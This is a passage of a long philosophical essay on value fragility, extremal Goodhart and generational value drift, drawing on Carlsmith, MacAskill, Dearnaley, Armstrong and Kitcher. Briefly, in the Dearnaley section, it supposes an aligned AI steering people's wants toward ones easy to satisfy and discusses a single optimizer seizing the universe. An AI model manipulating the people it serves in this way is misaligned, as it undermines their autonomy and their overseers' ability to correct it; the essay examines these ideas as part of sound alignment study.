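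The general version of this argument is called *extremal Goodhart*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people aim at it. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, two similar goals, U and V, may be correlated across the limited range of situations that people normally meet. A very powerful agent searches a far larger range for whatever best satisfies V, and the two goals may be unrelated there. If they are, knowing that an outcome is the best possible for V doesn't help predict its score on U. Its expected score on U is then about the same as that of an outcome picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little.

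The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of the San Francisco Bay Area. Under both utilitarian and religious morality, people should give to charity and not rob the poor, but the two lead to entirely different outcomes when taken to their extremes.

Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, because its supporters still have to say when and why the two goals stop being correlated. Suppose that V equals U plus random error, and that U and the error follow bell curves of equal width. Then an outcome that scores very high on V will on average be half as far above the mean on U. U gains less than V, but raising V still raises U. An imperfect aim therefore isn't enough to cause disaster unless the relationship between U and V also breaks down in unfamiliar situations.

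Image-recognition networks show that this can happen. A network may identify photographs of cats very reliably, yet when engineers search without restriction for the image that produces its strongest "cat" response, they tend to get something like patterned static. This is consistent with Grace's point that a learned concept handles typical faces well, but it suggests that her reassurance holds as long as nobody searches for the input that maximizes the response.

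*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* separates two readings of the claim that slightly wrong goals are disastrous. The weaker reading is that every wrong goal becomes dangerous with enough optimization, though the amount may differ from goal to goal. The stronger reading is that one fixed amount is enough to make every wrong goal dangerous, however slight the error. If only the weaker reading is true, a very small error might stay harmless because no one ever reaches the level of power at which it becomes dangerous. The companion example supports only the weaker reading, because a society that never builds the companion loses nothing.

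### What strict fragility implies about other people

Carlsmith distinguishes three claims that discussions of fragility often merge. *Value fragility*, in his version, is the claim that if two agents' values would differ slightly even after full reflection, a future optimized intensely for one would be worth little to the other. *Extremely non-convergent reflection* is the claim that agents with slightly different psychologies would have at least somewhat different values after reflection. Either could be true without the other. Nearly all people might reach the same values if they thought long enough, even though any remaining difference would be ruinous. Or they might reach different values, each of which would produce a future the others could enjoy. Together, the two claims lead to *real-world divergence*, the claim that your ideal future would be nearly worthless to almost anyone else.

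He has doubts about all three. He expects that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values on reflection, so he thinks non-convergence is probably false as stated. Fragility fails for some pairs of goals. Wanting to make at least one paperclip differs only slightly in description from wanting to make as many as possible, but an agent with the first goal leaves nearly everything as it was. Fragility also fails if an agent has some concern for what others want, because a small share of a very large future could satisfy those others well. Somebody who mainly wants there to be no suffering would not much mind a universe of paperclips. He also would not be surprised if many of the futures that various people would choose after reflection were pretty great.

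In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith asks what would follow if the fragility of value held strictly. Yudkowsky's standard example of a worthless future is a universe that a machine has filled with paperclips. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with perfect experiences inside a machine. By Yudkowsky's account, such values destroy everything of worth. If the friends would keep their views on reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximizers relative to Yudkowsky. The same might be true of people who agree about almost everything. For example, two utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure would each fill the universe with something the other thinks worthless.

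The argument also applies within a single life. Reading a book, falling in love or even a bout of indigestion might slightly change a person's values for no good reason. On the strict view, she would then have to take control of the future immediately, because she could not trust her later self with it. Carlsmith presents this view as where the premises lead unless something stops them. He doesn't hold it himself or attribute it to Yudkowsky.

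People have similar brains, so careful thought might lead them to similar values, but nobody has shown how similar they must be for that to happen. Yudkowsky explains the danger from AI partly by the fact that the world corrects false beliefs but not goals. A wrong prediction fails, whereas a strange goal can be consistent and survive any amount of reflection. Carlsmith asks why that would not apply to humans, who also start from a tangle of motives and have to sort them out. He grants that humans start closer together than humans and machines do, but he calls convergence a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence.

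A reader of the essay objected that if every additional agent with different values made the future worse for everyone else, ordinary population growth would be a disaster for anyone already alive. Yet few people would expect to be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of eight billion, although their share of power would be ten times larger. People trade with strangers and learn from them without sharing their goals. The reader acknowledged that the argument might not hold for newcomers who were warlike or who formed a bloc against everyone else.

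Carlsmith thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining a single agent that takes over the universe and optimizes it as hard as possible. Human societies rely partly on preventing anyone from having that much power, and have never relied on identical values. But a balance of power does not remove the need for good values. If makers of staples and makers of thumbtacks shared the universe peacefully, it would still contain nothing but staples and thumbtacks. The same small drift in values may therefore be tolerable in a society where power is divided but not in a ruler whom nobody can remove.

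### How much modest moral errors might cost

The worst losses discussed so far come from minds that few people would call friendly. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that even a civilization most people would admire could miss most of the value that was possible. The essay was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term consequences of advanced AI. It sets the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a best feasible future, one that humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well, at 1. A future counts as "mostly great" if it scores at least 0.5. If a future is less than mostly great, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain. That is a strong claim to make about a pleasant world, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge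 that it isn't intuitive.

"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live almost as they like, at peace, on an Earth restored to health, and discusses flaws that its citizens might never notice. Philosophers disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasant experience, of getting what one wants, or of things like knowledge and friendship as well. These theories mostly give the same advice today, because health, money and education help on all of them. A civilization that could design new kinds of beings would have to choose between them. If it filled space with blissful machines and friendship turned out to matter too, it would have lost nearly all the value it could have created. A civilization devoted to knowledge and friendship might be a similar loss if only experience matters.

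Digital minds raise a similar problem. Owning them like software might be a vast injustice, but giving them votes could soon let them outnumber everyone else and take over. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, there is often no safe choice that every reasonable moral view would approve.

They suggest that one flaw could do so much damage because the value of a future may be a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. This is the √(xy) pattern with more goods. A civilization that scores 0.8 on each of five factors has a total value of 0.33, and one that is perfect on four but scores 0.1 on the fifth has a total value of 0.1. If the five scores are independent and every score is equally likely, the average future is worth about 0.03, while a future in the top thousandth is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half of that.

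This toy model's result depends on the choice to multiply its factors. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than nothing, although it is easy to imagine a future full of suffering. A better model might therefore give less weight to reaching the ideal and more to avoiding torment.

Much of the supposed loss also comes from scale. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources used well, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the value it could have. Many people will reply that one flourishing solar system is already most of what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that this view is harder to state than it looks. Suppose the value of good things levels off, so that one happy solar system is more than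 halfway to the maximum. If the disvalue of suffering is counted separately and levels off in the same way, then one solar system's worth of suffering, among 10²² stars, is enough to cancel more than half the value of everything else. Subtracting the suffering from the happiness before the levelling off avoids this problem. But then, in a universe where enormous amounts of each nearly balance, one extra happy solar system could lift the total from no better than extinction to mostly great. These are real difficulties for the formulas, but they are weaker evidence against a person who prefers the happy solar system and has no formula.

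A future can score low on this scale without resembling Yudkowsky's dull universe. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one as barren or hollow. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might score about that. It would be a tragedy only compared with what it could have been, and its people would have good reason to be glad they were alive. When Nesov says that drift makes the future much less good, he could mean a shortfall like this or the loss of everything worth having, and the second would be far more alarming.

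People may still hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's sequel, *Convergence and Compromise*, notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. The comparison is reassuring only if people are still aiming for the target. Engineers could tell when a plane had crashed, but people whose values had drifted might be entirely satisfied with the result, particularly if they had also engineered their children to be satisfied.

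MacAskill and Moorhouse list drift into worthlessness among the ways to lose most of the value of the future. They also list the opposite mistake, in which a society preserves the values of the early twenty-first century and misses whatever it would have learned by thinking further. Because the factors are multiplied, either mistake can cause a large loss. If a society already scores 0.1 on one factor, perhaps because of how it treats animals, and fixes its values at that point, it loses nine tenths of what it could have had, even though its values never drifted.

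## How small acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one

A society could lose most of what it once valued without ever taking a step that people opposed at the time. Even if each generation thinks over the next one's values and approves of them, the first generation might not approve of the last one's. Similarly, each house on a street is next door to the following one, but the first may be far from the fortieth.

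One generation accepts another if, on reflection, it would be content for the other's values to replace its own. In a series of generations numbered 0 to N, generation 0 may accept generation 1, generation 1 may accept generation 2, and so on, while generation 0 rejects generation N. These judgments are consistent, because later generations, rather than generation 0, accept the later steps. Anyone who defends the final result because people agreed to every step must also show that if one generation accepts a second, and the second accepts a third, then the first accepts the third, which is not true in general.

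### The arithmetic of 400 steps

A set of values can be represented as a point, with the distance between two points measuring how much two generations' values differ. If each generation moves 0.01 from the one before and accepts any values within 0.05 of its own, every step is well within the tolerance. But if all the steps go in the same direction, generation 6 is 0.06 from generation 0, which would already reject its values. Generation 400 is 4 units from the start, or 80 times the tolerance.

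If each step goes in a random direction, much but not all of the movement cancels out. The square of the final distance is the sum of the squares of the steps, plus a term for each pair of steps. That term is positive when the two steps point in roughly the same direction and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. These terms average to zero, so the average squared distance after n steps is n × 0.01², and the typical distance is 0.01 × √n. It reaches the tolerance after 25 steps and is 0.2, or four times the tolerance, after 400. Random drift can happen without anyone pushing in a particular direction, though it is much slower than a steady push and would typically take 160,000 steps to cover 4 units.

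A walker on a line has only two directions, so he keeps returning to his starting point by chance. In many dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to the direction back, and a step at right angles takes him slightly farther away. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk on a grid is certain to return to its starting point in one or two dimensions, but not in three or more. The chance of return is about 34 per cent in three dimensions, and roughly 1 in 2d when the number of dimensions, d, is large.

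The calculation shows that values would become different, not that they would become bad. A drift of 0.2 spread over a million features changes each of them very little, and many may matter no more than a taste in flowers. The calculation also leaves out anything that pulls values back. If some force undid 2 per cent of the accumulated distance in each generation, random drift would level off at about 0.05. Limiting a steady drift in one direction to the same level would take a pull of 20 per cent. Inherited human nature may supply such a pull, since children are born with much the same appetites and attachments whatever their grandparents came to believe.

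### What the heap of sand adds

The problem resembles an ancient puzzle. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains do not make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) credits the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. "Sorites" comes from the Greek word for "heap". The premise that one grain makes no difference is called the tolerance of the word "heap".

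This paradox appears when one judge assesses the whole series. Generation 0 finds the values of generation 1 acceptable, and a single step of 0.01 seems too small to make acceptable values unacceptable. Yet generation 0 finds the values of generation 400 unacceptable. In the numerical example, its verdict changes at generation 6, but only because the example sets an exact tolerance, which real people don't have. The chain of generations is not itself a case of the paradox, because its premises can all be true without leading to an absurd conclusion.

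Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the reasoning, and their solutions suggest different policies. Epistemicists hold that "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. If "acceptable" is like that, some generation is the last with acceptable values and no one can identify it, which is a reason to stop well short of where the boundary might be. Supervaluationists think that every way of making the word precise puts the boundary somewhere, but no particular place is the true one. People would then have to decide where to draw the line, within the limits set by the word's meaning. On theories that allow degrees of truth, "these values are still acceptable" becomes slightly less true at each step, so a society should track the total change rather than wait for an alarming step.

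Contextualists observe that people treat two neighbouring cases alike when they compare them, and so never find a boundary where they are looking. This is a reason to doubt any safeguard that only compares each generation with the one before. Diana Raffman holds that a vague word has many equally permissible stopping places, each arbitrary. On her view, a society that stopped at generation 5 would not be making a mistake, though it could not prove that stopping at generation 4 or 6 would have been one.

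None of these solutions implies that the end of the series is acceptable just because no single step made it unacceptable. Some philosophers do accept the paradox, but if we start from the unacceptable end, the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that even generation 1 is unacceptable, so it can't be used to defend drift.

Courts already draw arbitrary lines. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, describes Timothy Endicott's example of a law that requires prosecution "within a reasonable time". One day makes no difference to whether a delay is reasonable, yet in a series of otherwise identical defendants, each of whom has waited one day longer than the last, a court must at some point try one and release the next.

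A person can also reach a bad result through acceptable steps even if his values never change. In a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man wears a device that gives electric shocks at settings from 0 to 1,000. Each increase is too small to feel and earns him $10,000, so he always has reason to accept it. At 1,000 he has $10 million and would gladly return it all to be back at 0. White (2017) explains that the usual solution is to choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it, but considers this incomplete. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, argue that he can stop anywhere within a blurred range and doesn't need an exact point, because his goal of a life reasonably free of pain has no definite moment of success or failure. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that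 the puzzle may be just another version of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. All of these philosophers assume that the man hates pain as much at setting 500 as he did at 0.

### Gandhi's pills

Scott Alexander removes that assumption in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die. Then he gets the same offer for a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone and the money could save lives.

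Gandhi then receives the offer repeatedly. Suppose the original Gandhi, after careful thought, would go down to 95 per cent and no further, for a total of $5 million. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95 per cent of the old pacifism and doesn't think that 90 would be a disaster. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor up to 5 per cent more murderous than himself, the series ends with Gandhi killing people in the streets of Delhi.

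Refusing the first pill would avoid this, but Gandhi would give up a million dollars to prevent a difference that might never show. Alexander recommends fixing a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Five is a *Schelling point*, an arbitrary place that matters because people treat it as the dividing line. Gandhi needs the oath or the friend because once he is at 95 per cent, he will want to move the line to 90.

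Foresight can sometimes replace the oath. Suppose there are exactly 100 pills, and each Gandhi takes another only if he expects the final total to be no more than five above what he has already taken. A Gandhi who has taken 95 will take the rest. One who has taken 94 refuses, because he can see that the next pill would lead to all 100, six more than he has taken. Those who have taken between 89 and 93 can safely go on to 94, but one who has taken 88 refuses, because 94 is six more. The stopping points continue at intervals of six, down to 4, so the original Gandhi takes four pills and stops, with $4 million and 96 per cent of his pacifism. This works only if each Gandhi knows how many pills there are and how his successors will reason. With 96 pills, he would take none. The example still shows that tolerating small steps leads to disaster only when people don't look further along the chain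 or can't tell what is there.

Alexander concludes that slippery slopes exist when a policy changes people's willingness or ability to oppose the next one. Not every first step has that effect. Several European countries, for example, banned Holocaust denial years ago and have not gone on to ban unpopular opinions in general.

### A feedback loop between people and AI

In 2026 Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, argued that a society could slide in this way even after it had learned to make AI do what people want. He supposes that a superhuman AI is aligned, meaning that it wants whatever the humans alive at the time want, and that it keeps studying them to find out what that is. He also supposes that people can now change their own motives with drugs, implants, gene editing and very persuasive media. The AI would affect what people want, which would then determine what it does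 next. Dearnaley compares this to fixing a weathervane to the front of a self-driving car and programming the car to go wherever the vane points.

A loop like this has no fixed point near present-day values unless something supplies one. It might settle down, swing back and forth, race off in one direction or wander. Dearnaley guesses that it would wander. He estimates that a full description of human values would have around a billion dimensions, in which a random walk has almost no chance of returning to its start. Most people would endorse each change on reflection, yet the result might have almost nothing in common with human values, or with anything people today would want after further thought. He expects the wandering to end eventually in value lock-in, around whatever values society has reached by then. He puts the chance of such an outcome at roughly 50 per cent.

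According to a standard argument, an intelligent agent will protect its goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder. Dearnaley had pointed out in earlier work that this would not stop human values from drifting. If an AI's goal is to give people what they want, the goal stays the same when their wants change, just as a man who aims to wear the latest fashions keeps that aim while he replaces his clothes. The AI might even have a reason to steer people towards wants that are easy to satisfy. Dearnaley also does not think the AI could follow the values people would have had without its influence, because nobody can say what those would be in a society that AI has transformed.

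One reply was that a competent AI would foresee this. It would understand that people don't know in detail what they want, and wouldn't simply do whatever they asked at each moment. One critic thought that it could at least cure diseases, set up a system to prevent the creation of more such AIs, and switch itself off. The pill calculation partly supports this reply, since foresight is what stops the slide. But foresight doesn't determine whom the AI should serve. An AI that serves the people of 2300 has no obvious reason to protect the wishes of people in 2030, unless the people of 2300 still care about those wishes or its builders gave it a goal beyond serving the living.

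The same critic argued that terminal values should not change at all. New facts can correct instrumental values, but changing a terminal value can only make the future worse by the person's current standard, so an aligned AI ought to lock terminal values in at once. Dearnaley answered that people are often unsure which of their values are terminal. Evolution made thirst feel like an end in itself, although it serves survival, and most people would give it up if they could do so safely. Many people also want to change what they want, such as those who pay for appetite-reducing drugs or a Christian who prays to become a better Christian. The critic regarded the drug as a means to other ends, which seems right, but the Christian is a harder case for him. If someone values improving her own values as an end in itself, a lock would frustrate that terminal value to protect the others.

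Another reader did not see what would keep values changing, since people who changed them only to remove inconsistencies would stop once none were left. Dearnaley replied that fashion also changes values. At present human nature pulls fashions back, but if a society edited its children to love blue cheese while it was in fashion, their love of it would outlast the fashion. He agreed that people might correct a few faults in human nature and then stop. His figure of 50 per cent is therefore a guess about how long people will go on editing themselves, and nobody has any experience to base it on.

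### Whose verdict counts

The case for trusting the first generation's judgment is that it was not shaped by the drift it is judging. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended this view in *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), which argues against coherent extrapolated volition. He imagines wanting to be more altruistic and changing himself accordingly. His second self extends the concern to animals, and later ones extend it to all sentient creatures, all living things, everything worthwhile and then everything that exists. The seventh notices that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks, and decides to destroy all life so that the remaining objects are left undisturbed. Each self chose to become the next. Armstrong does not think this development justifies the seventh self's values, since torture could also make him accept almost any values. Knowing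 where the changes lead, he wants to stop making them.

His readers disagreed about where he should leave it. One thought the first change was the mistake, because "more altruistic" was too vague a thing to wish for. Another blamed only the last, since the earlier ones at least had reasons. A third was reminded of an eighteenth-century white man who refuses rights to black people because women would get them next. Such a man would have predicted the future correctly and rejected it on reflection, and most people today think he would have been wrong to reject it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* similarly asks how ancient Greeks who built a powerful AI could have avoided dooming everyone after them. Even if they realized they might be mistaken, they could not have listed their mistakes.

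The last generation knows from experience what the first can only guess at. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives the example of people who are fairly indifferent to having a child and become devoted to it once it arrives. It would be odd to say that only their earlier indifference counts. But a last generation will approve of almost anything if the process that shaped it was thorough enough. Workers whose employers had edited them to love drudgery would strongly approve of it, and Bostrom's uninhabited society would have nobody to judge the outcome.

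Neighbouring generations are well placed to judge a change in values because they know both the old and the new at first hand. They are alive when the choice arises, they bear its consequences, and they don't impose their values on people centuries away. The gradual acceptance of interest on loans had only this kind of endorsement. It would be unreasonable to require every parent to check a change against medieval values. A neighbouring generation's approval is good evidence about a single step, but it can't show how far values have moved in total.

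Pettigrew proposes a compromise for individuals. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for all of them. She may favour her own values somewhat, but she must give some weight to the values of the selves who will live with the decision, and perhaps also to those of past selves who made sacrifices for her. He leaves the exact weights open. The idea is attractive for decisions such as adoption or emigration, but it is difficult to extend to a long chain of generations. If all 401 generations in the numerical example had equal votes, the first would have only one. Most of the others would hold their opinions because of the drift they were voting on, so a different choice at the start would have produced voters with different opinions.

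A reader of Armstrong's post suggested a more promising combination: the first self and the seventh argue, and the seventh's values stand only if the first is convinced. When another reader asked what would stop the seventh from using hypnosis, the proposer ruled out any method that either side would consider unfair if it knew all the facts. The first generation then judges by its own standards, but with the last generation's evidence. This test would probably let a medieval canon lawyer change his mind about interest, and Armstrong's seventh self would have great trouble defending the rocks. The proposer admitted that a racist might hear everything and remain a racist, so the test would sometimes block an improvement. It also relies on a distinction between convincing people and manipulating them, which nobody in the exchange defined.

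### Does it help that the change is slow?

Nesov thought the loss was the same whether values changed suddenly or gradually. This is correct about the final result, but the pace can still matter along the way. When change is gradual, people can see some of the effects of one small change before they make another, and those who dislike it have time to organize, argue or move away. They also don't suddenly find themselves in a society whose values are entirely foreign to them.

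These benefits depend on people still being able and willing to turn back. Gandhi can wait as long as he likes between pills, but the time doesn't help him if each pill weakens his wish to stop. Slow change can also go unnoticed because the people who would have objected to the total have died. If values move steadily by 0.01 per generation, people who compare themselves only with their grandparents see a difference of 0.02 and have no cause for alarm. They would have to compare themselves with ancestors six generations back to see that the total had passed 0.05.

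If each step takes a generation of 25 years, 400 steps take 10,000 years. A society that edited its motives every month would take the same 400 steps in about 33 years, and many of the people who had agreed to the first step would still be alive at the end. Any who had declined the later edits could say whether the result was what they had agreed to.

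## Telling moral learning from drift and manipulation

Armstrong's first and seventh selves can settle their dispute by argument only if someone can say what separates convincing a person from manipulating him. Any society that wants to keep learning about morality needs the same distinction. One way to draw it is to ask whether the new values are better than the old. Another is to ask how people came to hold them. These tests can give different answers. A hypnotist who, without permission, cures a man of his cruelty to dogs has improved the man's values by a bad process.

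### What "better" can mean

A moral realist thinks some moral claims are true whatever anybody believes. On this view, new values are better if they are closer to the true ones, and a whole society could fail to notice an improvement, just as whole societies once failed to notice that the Earth moves. The earlier generation has no special authority on this view. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that makes them unreliable. For example, a strong preference for one's own group might have spread whether or not it was justified. Such arguments support drastic revisions to human values. A realist who accepts them might welcome a change that almost everyone alive would reject, and regret any successful effort to prevent it.

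Other philosophers think new values are better if they are closer to what people would endorse on reflection. On this view too, people can be wrong about their values, since they often hold values they would drop if they understood them better. But the result may depend on who does the reflecting. A slaveholder and a woman he has enslaved might each think for years and still disagree, so the same change could be an improvement by her standard and a loss by his.

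A relativist thinks that right and wrong depend on the standards of a particular culture. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) says that some relativists conclude that talk of moral progress makes no sense, because comparing two moralities would require a standard that belongs to neither. A relativist can still call abolition an improvement by her own society's standards and oppose the return of slavery as fiercely as any realist. She can also say that a society improved by its own standards when it stopped making exceptions to them. But she has to admit that a society could bring slavery back and call that an improvement too, and that no neutral standard would show it to be wrong.

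Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, argues that these disagreements affect how much is at stake. Someone might describe drift by saying that society's values will change and that people have preferences about how. Dai compares this to saying the same about mathematicians and their beliefs. Many mathematicians would object that they want their beliefs to be true. If there are correct values, a future built on the wrong ones could be an enormous loss that nobody living in it notices, whereas if there are only preferences, the people of the future will at least get what they want.

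### Progress without a destination

The philosopher Philip Kitcher tries to explain moral progress without any moral truths to aim at. He thinks our ancestors invented morality as a "social technology" because their sympathy for one another was limited. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* reports that he rejects what he calls the Discovery View, on which people find moral truths that were there all along. In his view, people make progress when they change their practices to overcome the problems they face, which they can do without any idea of a perfect morality. A summary from the College of the Holy Cross describes this as "progress from rather than progress to".

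In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher treats progress as ethics getting better at its original function, remedying failures of altruism. In *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, Buchanan objects that Kitcher equivocates about that function and so fails to explain progress. In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments* (2012), Kitcher says that people have typically made progress blindly, and he hopes that understanding how they did it will make further progress more reliable.

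Kitcher's later work describes a procedure for this. Someone asks for relief from a situation, and if the others agree that it is urgent, they propose remedies and try them out. Everyone affected takes part, has the best available information, and treats the others with sympathy and as equals. A remedy is justified if everyone affected would endorse it under these conditions. A change counts as progress if people would keep it however long they continued the process. Kitcher knows that no actual conversation meets these conditions, but he thinks real ones can come closer than they do.

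Kitcher's procedure begins with a complaint, but the people who are worst off may not complain. He discusses women who have accepted a narrow role because everyone around them thinks it natural. He calls this false consciousness, and recommends that societies periodically review such restrictions even when nobody objects. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) argues that he has no grounds for this advice if progress is whatever the procedure produces. A reason to look for problems nobody has reported must come from some standard outside the conversation. This gap is serious for value drift, since workers who had come to love drudgery would not complain.

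In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell start from examples of progress, such as the decline of slavery and the abolition of the most cruel punishments, and sort them into ten types. These include better compliance with valid norms, better moral concepts, better reasoning, and a better understanding of who has moral standing. Another type is "proper demoralization", in which people rightly stop condemning something harmless. One of their examples is lending money at interest. Like Kitcher, they don't think moral progress has a final destination. They also deny that caring about more things is always progress, since giving moral standing to a river or a sacred object can place unacceptable burdens on beings who have interests of their own.

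Buchanan and Powell distinguish moral progress from mere improvement. Homicide rates in Europe have fallen about fiftyfold since 1450. If this happened because kings suppressed violence for their own advantage and their subjects feared punishment, it was an improvement, but people had not become morally better. In 212 the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to the free men of the Roman Empire, and some historians suspect that he wanted more taxpayers or recruits. Moral progress in what Buchanan and Powell call the robust sense requires people to have improved or exercised their moral powers, such as reasoning about right and wrong or acting from moral motives. They judge a change partly by its result and partly by how it came about. However, they assume from the start that the examples on their list are good ones. Sauer and colleagues report the complaint that this method takes present-day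 opinion for granted and may reinforce it.

### Why the past looks like a climb

People who judge history by their own values will usually find that past values moved closer to theirs over time, even if the changes were random. Suppose values drifted randomly over the same 400 steps of 0.01 as before, and generation 400 takes its own values to be correct. Generation 0 will typically seem to them 0.2 away from the truth, generation 300 only 0.1 away, and generation 399 just 0.01. They will see slow progress that speeds up as it approaches their own time. But generation 400 on any other path would see the same pattern, even if that path had led them to admire cruelty.

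One reply is that people do not always approve of where history has taken them. The philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Alasdair MacIntyre, for example, both thought modern Western morality had become incoherent. But they were judging by standards they had come to hold, so their dissent does little to answer the worry.

Slavery, torture, war and capital punishment have all declined in recent centuries. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that only the existence of moral truths explains why the change was so recent and so consistent in direction. In his view, the least biased people tend to be influential, so their views spread. The recency is weak evidence for this, since a random walk also seems to speed up near its end. The common direction is better evidence, because random drift would not move many practices the same way at once, but it could have causes other than moral truth. Nathan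 Cofnas and Jeroen Hopster argue that liberal values spread because they offer people safety and help societies to cooperate and grow rich. Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries' values have recently moved apart, which makes the common direction less clear.

A better answer relies on facts that do not depend on anyone's values. Defenders of slavery claimed that it was natural and inevitable, and that Africans would not work unless forced. These claims were false, and people of any moral outlook could find that out. When people give up a practice because they discover that its defence rested on errors, they have learned something, whatever they later think of themselves.

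Another good answer appeals to standards that people held before the change. In 1688 a group of Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery by citing the rule that people should treat others as they would wish to be treated. Quaker slaveholders professed the same rule, so we can see that they were breaking their own principle without relying on modern values.

Kitcher's answer, that progress solves problems people had at the time, only partly succeeds. Enslaved people resisted, ran away and revolted long before abolition became respectable, so their complaint was not a later invention. But the planters also complained, about losing their property. Kitcher's ideal conversation would require a planter to regard the people he had enslaved as his equals, which he denied they were. Fuerstein suggests in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony* that the idea of progress may involve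 certain liberal commitments. If so, a planter who rejected those commitments could refuse to enter the conversation on Kitcher's terms.

The successful answers each apply to a single change. They do not show that the world as a whole is morally better than it was, and Buchanan and Powell do not claim this, since a gain in one area may come with a loss in another that nobody knows how to weigh against it. Anyone who believes in progress must also accept that if earlier people were deeply wrong without realizing it, people today may be too. A society that locked in its present values would therefore probably lock in some serious mistakes.

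### Was abolition only a change in beliefs?

Dearnaley's critic held that only instrumental values should change. If every good change in values were a change in instrumental values, a society could protect all its terminal values and lose nothing. The abolition of slavery is a good test of this claim, since almost everyone now agrees it was an improvement.

The claim fits part of what happened. Most people in Britain had never seen a slave ship. In 1788 abolitionists began to circulate a diagram of one, the *Brookes*, that showed rows of human figures packed side by side on its decks. Many who saw it already thought it was wrong to treat people like that, but had not known that British merchants were doing it. The diagram changed their beliefs about the trade without changing their values.

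The planters are harder to fit in. A man who ran a sugar estate could see what happened to a mother when he sold her child, and he sold the child anyway. His values might have been roughly

U = (his income) + w × (the welfare of the people he enslaved),

with w close to zero. If w is exactly zero, no fact about their suffering can change what he does. He would have to come to care about them, and that is a change in a terminal value. John Newton knew the trade as well as anyone. He captained slave ships in the early 1750s, but he did not publish his pamphlet against the trade until 1788. He can't have spent those decades waiting to learn what happened on board.

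Newton may always have valued every human being and only later understood what this required, but any change in values can be explained this way. Nora Ammann, who researches AI safety and the philosophy of agency, considers a man who comes to love poetry. A determined theorist can say that he always valued pleasure and has found a new way to get it. If he had come to despise poetry, the theorist could have said the same. Ammann objects that such an account explains too much, because it would fit whatever he came to value.

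To make the claim testable, its defender must name the deeper value in advance and ask whether a fully informed planter who held it would have freed his slaves. Some planters might have, but it is hard to believe that all would. A rule against any change in terminal values would therefore have let the British public learn about the slave ships while protecting the planters' indifference.

However, a change in terminal values need not be drift. A planter might come to care about the people on his estate because he takes seriously the rule about treating others as he would wish to be treated. He would be following a standard he already accepted, so his metamorals would guide the change even though no new fact did. Some good changes in values are therefore not instrumental, and checking only whether a terminal value has changed is not enough to identify drift.

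### Two people who love jazz

Ammann offers a test of how values change that does not require knowing which values are better. Her 2023 argument has three premises: human values are malleable, some ways of changing them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems can increasingly affect how they change.

Ammann supports the first premise by pointing out that people keep meeting situations they had never imagined and have to form an attitude to them. She argues that these attitudes were not there all along, waiting to emerge. Her example is a child who hates violence, who might become a pacifist or might decide that only a strong state with a monopoly on force can keep people safe. His early feelings fit both outcomes, so it makes little sense to say that he already held one of these views. She counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone another way. It may replace an old value,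 add a new one, or refine an existing one, as when someone who thought honesty meant only not lying comes to think that it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

To support the second premise, she describes two people who come to love jazz. Daniel once dozed off at a concert while his friend listened enthralled. He suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love the music as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it. She ends up with the same taste as Daniel. Nearly everyone would object to what happened to Elsa, and the objection cannot be to loving jazz itself.

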